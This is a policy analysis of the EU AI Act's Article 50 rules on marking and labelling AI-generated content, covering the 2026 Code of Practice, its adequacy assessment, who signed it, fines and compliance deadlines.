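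Article 50(5) requires disclosure by the time of first exposure, and the Commission applies this deadline to each new viewer. A notice in the terms of use is not enough. Under the Code, the icon must therefore be on the image itself, for example in the top right corner, or in an overlay that appears to be on it. In a video, the icon must appear at the beginning, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals, since people may start watching halfway through.

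An audio deepfake must begin with a short spoken disclaimer, with reminders in long or live recordings where appropriate. If a screen is available, as on a phone, listeners must also be given a visual label. For text, the label belongs at the top, near the headline or in a colophon at the beginning, and may cover only the AI-generated part. A company that shows employees a deepfake of its chief executive in a training course can tell them beforehand instead of labelling it.

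Signatories also need internal procedures proportionate to their size, and must correct wrong or missing labels after a substantiated report. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) explains that media service providers, as defined by the European Media Freedom Act, can rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the text exemption. Other signatories must identify who is responsible and describe the staff and procedures they use for review. Relying on existing procedures saves newspapers from duplicating work, but the value to readers depends on how carefully each newsroom checks AI-generated copy.

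### Too many labels or too few

CCIA (2025) publicised Barata Mir's argument that the Code should focus on systems that pose real risks of impersonation or deception, and should exempt assistive tools such as spell checkers to preserve public trust. The Commission largely accepted the point about assistive tools, but it did not limit the labelling duty to impersonation. Because it interprets "existing" broadly, the duty also covers many pictures of people who do not exist.

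AlgoSoc, an academic research programme that contributed to the drafting of the deployer rules, warned that people may assume unlabelled content is human-made. The exemption for reviewed text makes that mistake more likely, because a newspaper can publish an AI-written article without saying so. AlgoSoc suggested a quality label showing how the publisher had used AI and what safeguards it had applied. Bontcheva and colleagues did not adopt this idea because they see the label as information about a text's origin, not its trustworthiness. That view is a poor defence of the exemption, since review makes an article more trustworthy without changing its origin. The better defence is that readers have an identifiable editor to hold to account.

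*Drowning in AI Slop* reviews studies that give some support to AlgoSoc's concern. They found that labels can help people recognise AI-generated content, but can also reduce belief in true claims and increase belief in misleading AI-generated content that has no label. Engagement with labelled posts can also fall, which gives deployers a commercial reason to interpret their duties narrowly.

*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) criticised the March draft for leaving the thresholds unclear and called for ways to challenge incorrect labels. It cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings in which 37.3% of the videos examined were harmless but carried a warning. Such errors are a greater risk when platforms label other people's posts than under Article 50(4), where deployers label their own content and know whether they used AI.

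Her criticism of the thresholds still applies after the Guidelines. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, pairs of researchers applied criteria based on the Guidelines and agreed on whether a post was a deepfake only about 84% of the time. Unlike the researchers, a deployer knows how the content was made, but must still predict whether the most credulous part of the audience would believe it.

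## Approval, a changed mandate and the start of application, July to December 2026

On 8 July 2026, four weeks after publishing the Code, the Commission issued an opinion concluding that the Code adequately covers the duties in Article 50(2), (4) and (5) and helps put them into effect. The AI Board agreed the next day, according to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the law firm MLGTS. Providers and deployers can therefore rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance anywhere in the EU, wherever they are headquartered.

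Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that both bodies agreed with the premise behind the Code's two layers of marking, that no single technique can yet meet all four of the Act's quality requirements. The Board also noted that the Code's eight commitments cover both providers and deployers, according to European Outdoor Group's *EC unveils final Code of Practice on AI-generated content*. These reasons concern the Code's design and coverage, and neither depends on measuring how well the marks survive in use.

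The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the legal basis for the assessment was Article 50(7) in its original wording and that the procedure came from Article 56(6). The Commission could also have approved the Code by implementing act, but it took the lesser step of giving an opinion. The Commission and the AI Board only found the Code adequate, and it remained voluntary, although Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* records it as "adopted" on 9 July.

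By then the lawmakers had agreed to replace the provision. The Omnibus is dated 8 July, the same day as the Commission's opinion, and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the Commission had waited for the new wording, it would have had six days left before Article 50 applied. It was also collecting signatures conditional on a positive assessment.

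### The amended paragraph 7

| | Original wording | Wording since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who encourages and facilitates codes | AI Office | Commission |
| Duties that codes help to implement | Detection and labelling | Detection, marking and labelling |
| How a code gains recognition | The Commission may approve it by implementing act | The Commission must assess whether following it is adequate to ensure compliance with paragraphs 2 and 4, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
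| If the Commission finds a code inadequate | It may set common rules by implementing act | Unchanged |

The change of facilitator makes little difference, because the Act already treated the AI Office as part of the Commission. The addition of "marking" matters slightly more, because half of the Code concerns marking and the original paragraph only implied it through the word "detection".

The amended paragraph, as the European Commission reproduces it, strengthens the Code's position by expressly requiring a test against the marking and labelling duties, which the earlier text did not. It also limits that position, because it no longer mentions approval by implementing act, a binding measure that would presumably have obliged national authorities to recognise the Code. Article 50 still does not say that those who follow an adequate code may rely on it. That benefit comes from the Commission's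 and the Board's conclusions.

The July assessments do not fully match the new procedure. Under the amended paragraph, the Commission decides after the Board gives its opinion, but in July the Commission gave its assessment first. The July assessments also covered paragraph 5, on the timing and clarity of disclosure, which the new test leaves out. The amended paragraph does not specify what happens to earlier assessments. The Commission considers that a single assessment under the new procedure has the same legal effects as the two separate assessments under the old one, and in November it still presented the Code as adequate based on the July findings.

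The Commission cannot set common rules as long as it considers the Code adequate. If it changed its mind, for example because tools for removing watermarks had improved, it could replace the voluntary measures with binding rules that would also apply to companies that had not signed the Code.

### Supervision and fines

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The European Commission describes the AI Office's role as limited. The Office supervises systems that come from the same company as the general-purpose AI model they are built on, and systems integrated into the very large platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. These categories may cover few companies, but they probably include the most widely used chatbots, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build theirs on their own models. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible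 for systems that the EU's own institutions use.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, and for the slightly larger companies that EU law calls small mid-caps, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts, according to an edition of an AI law newsletter, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). An app developer with a turnover of €4 million therefore risks a fine of at most €120,000, while a company with €10 billion risks up to €300 million.

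Companies outside the EU can also face these fines. Under the Guidelines, a deployer who posts a deepfake on the open internet may have to label it even if it isn't aimed at Europeans. The law firm Reed Smith concludes that such a deployer will find it hard to avoid the duty without blocking access from the EU. The Commission is more lenient about unforeseeable use, and says the duties should not apply merely because someone brings a system's output into the EU incidentally or without authorisation.

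### What a signature secures

A company can sign the Code's section for providers, its section for deployers, or both, but it cannot choose individual commitments within a section. A senior executive has to sign. The company may withdraw later, but it then loses the benefits of signing. Developers of AI models and suppliers of marking tools may sign the providers' section even though Article 50(2) does not bind them.

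The main benefit of signing is a narrower inspection. According to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), enforcement will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so an authority would start by asking a signatory whether it had carried out the prescribed measures. A company that has not signed must first persuade the authority that its own method is good enough. The Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information or access, because authorities know less about how they comply. Reed Smith adds that authorities may treat adherence as a mitigating factor when they set a fine.

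The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to provide interoperable watermark detectors. The Act has required interoperable solutions, as far as technically feasible, since 2 August 2026 for new systems and since 2 December 2026 for older ones. By finding the Code adequate, the Commission and the Board in effect accepted the later date for signatories. A company outside the Code whose detector is not interoperable in January 2027 will have to argue for itself that nothing better was feasible.

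These benefits have limits. Under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Faegre Drinker tells clients that signing is not a safe harbour. A provider might apply both layers of marking, test them and document the results, and an authority might still consider its watermark too fragile.

The Commission has promised narrower inspections, but it will not carry out most of them. It will supervise companies such as OpenAI, which provides both the model and the chatbot. A small firm that builds an image app on another company's model will normally answer to a national authority. That authority has good reason to follow the assessment of the Commission and the Board, particularly because the member states sit on the Board, but their opinion does not bind it.

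Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers will find it harder than deployers to avoid comparison with it. Declining to sign is not a breach, and an authority can fine a company only for failing to meet Article 50 itself. A deployer who clearly labels a deepfake can show that it complies without relying on the Code, because anyone can see the label. Providers have to show that an invisible mark is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and the Commission says that those who have not signed may need to carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with the Code's. No other EU-wide method has passed an adequacy assessment, so they have no rival standard to cite.

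### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, roughly half of them small or recently founded companies. By 18 November the European Commission counted 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The signatories to the providers' section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia.

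The deployers are a more mixed group. They include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, the jeweller Bulgari, several Greek and Lithuanian news outlets, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors, as well as the advertising company Dentsu and several McCann offices in south-eastern Europe. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are not listed as deployers. They have committed to the Code's rules on marking what their systems produce, but not to its rules on labelling deepfakes that they publish themselves, where only the Act's duties apply to them.

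The list of 18 November does not include Amazon, Apple, xAI, Adobe or ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. It also omits Midjourney and Stability AI, which make image generators, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. These companies may still mark their output, and they have the same legal duties as the signatories if they offer generative systems in the EU. Large, well-known companies felt able to stay out, which is some evidence that signing is voluntary in practice. Without them, the number of signatories is a poor guide to how much AI-generated content the Code covers, since one popular image generator may produce more pictures than dozens of the small firms on the list.

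### Four months' grace

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for businesses, points out that transparency was the main new task for companies on that day because the Omnibus had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain the changes to the Act mainly by delays in writing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

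Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). No other paragraph of Article 50 had a later deadline for existing systems, so existing chatbots had to tell people from 2 August that they were talking to an AI system.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Transparency Deadline Compressed to December 2, 2026*, a news brief on the political agreement of 7 May, reports that the negotiators cut the period from six months, which would have run until 2 February 2027, to three. The brief is right that the period was shortened, but 2 August to 2 December is four months. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

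Providers of existing systems had almost six months between the Code's publication and their deadline, while anyone launching a new system on 2 August had less than eight weeks.

### Four cases

If the image generator behind the fake photograph of the actor drinking a lemonade went on the market in June 2026, its provider did not have to mark any output until 2 December. Since then, the provider has had to mark every new picture that falls under the duty.

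If the same provider launched a second generator in September, that system had to mark its pictures from the first day, because the grace period applies to each system rather than to the company. In October, a customer could therefore have made a similar picture with each generator and found a mark in only one of the pictures.

Suppose the advertising agency used the June generator to make the photograph in August and published it that month. The agency had to label it, because the grace period does not cover deployers. But the label may have been the only disclosure. If someone cropped it out and reposted the picture, software might have had no watermark or metadata to detect.

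If the agency had made the photograph in July, it would not have to label it, even if it published it in September. Under the Commission's Guidelines, the exemption for images, audio and video depends on when they were generated. This is a late change from the Commission's earlier advice on signing the Code, which exempted only content "generated and already made available" before 2 August and so would not have covered a photograph first published in September.

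Reed Smith explains that the rule for text is different and depends on the date of publication. An AI-generated article on pension reform written in July needs a label if it is published in August, unless someone has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

Convenience explains this difference better than the Act's purpose does, since a viewer in September is just as likely to believe a deepfake from July as one from August. Companies hold large archives of pictures, and the Commission says it does not expect them to audit their databases or change printed packaging, though it encourages them to label old material where they can. The rule also creates a problem of proof, because a file from a generator that did not yet mark its output may carry no reliable record of when it was made. An authority would often have to depend on the deployer's own records.

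### When the Guidelines took effect

The Guidelines of 20 July were final in substance, and law firms described them as final, but the Commission had formally approved only the content of a draft. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission explained that it would adopt the Guidelines once they had been translated into all the EU's languages, and that they would apply only from then.

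The Official Journal published them on 12 November 2026 under the reference C/2026/6005, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia's European documentation centre. By then, Article 50 had applied for more than three months, and existing providers had twenty days until their marking deadline.

The delay probably mattered little to companies trying to comply, since they could already read the text in July and the Guidelines are not binding. It could matter in a dispute over content published that autumn. A deployer who published an unlabelled picture of an invented person in September could point out that the Commission's broad reading of "existing" was not yet formally applicable. An authority could reply that the Guidelines only interpret a duty that was already in force.

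### The autumn and the December deadline

In July, the Commission announced a plan to launch two task forces of signatories in September. Companies would use them to share good practice, report on how the measures were working and help improve the techniques. The Commission's list of signatories still carried that announcement when it was updated on 18 November.

On 17 September the AI Board met to discuss subjects including enforcement priorities, the new transparency duties and cooperation between market surveillance authorities. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, compares the agenda to the operating plan of a regulator that already has a caseload. The agenda is weak evidence for that comparison, because authorities would also need to set priorities before opening any cases.

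The grace period ended on 2 December, and the marking duty now applies to both older and newer systems. A ban that the Omnibus had added to the Act took effect the same day. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether or not the output is marked. A provider breaches the ban if the system is meant for that purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for failing to mark or label.
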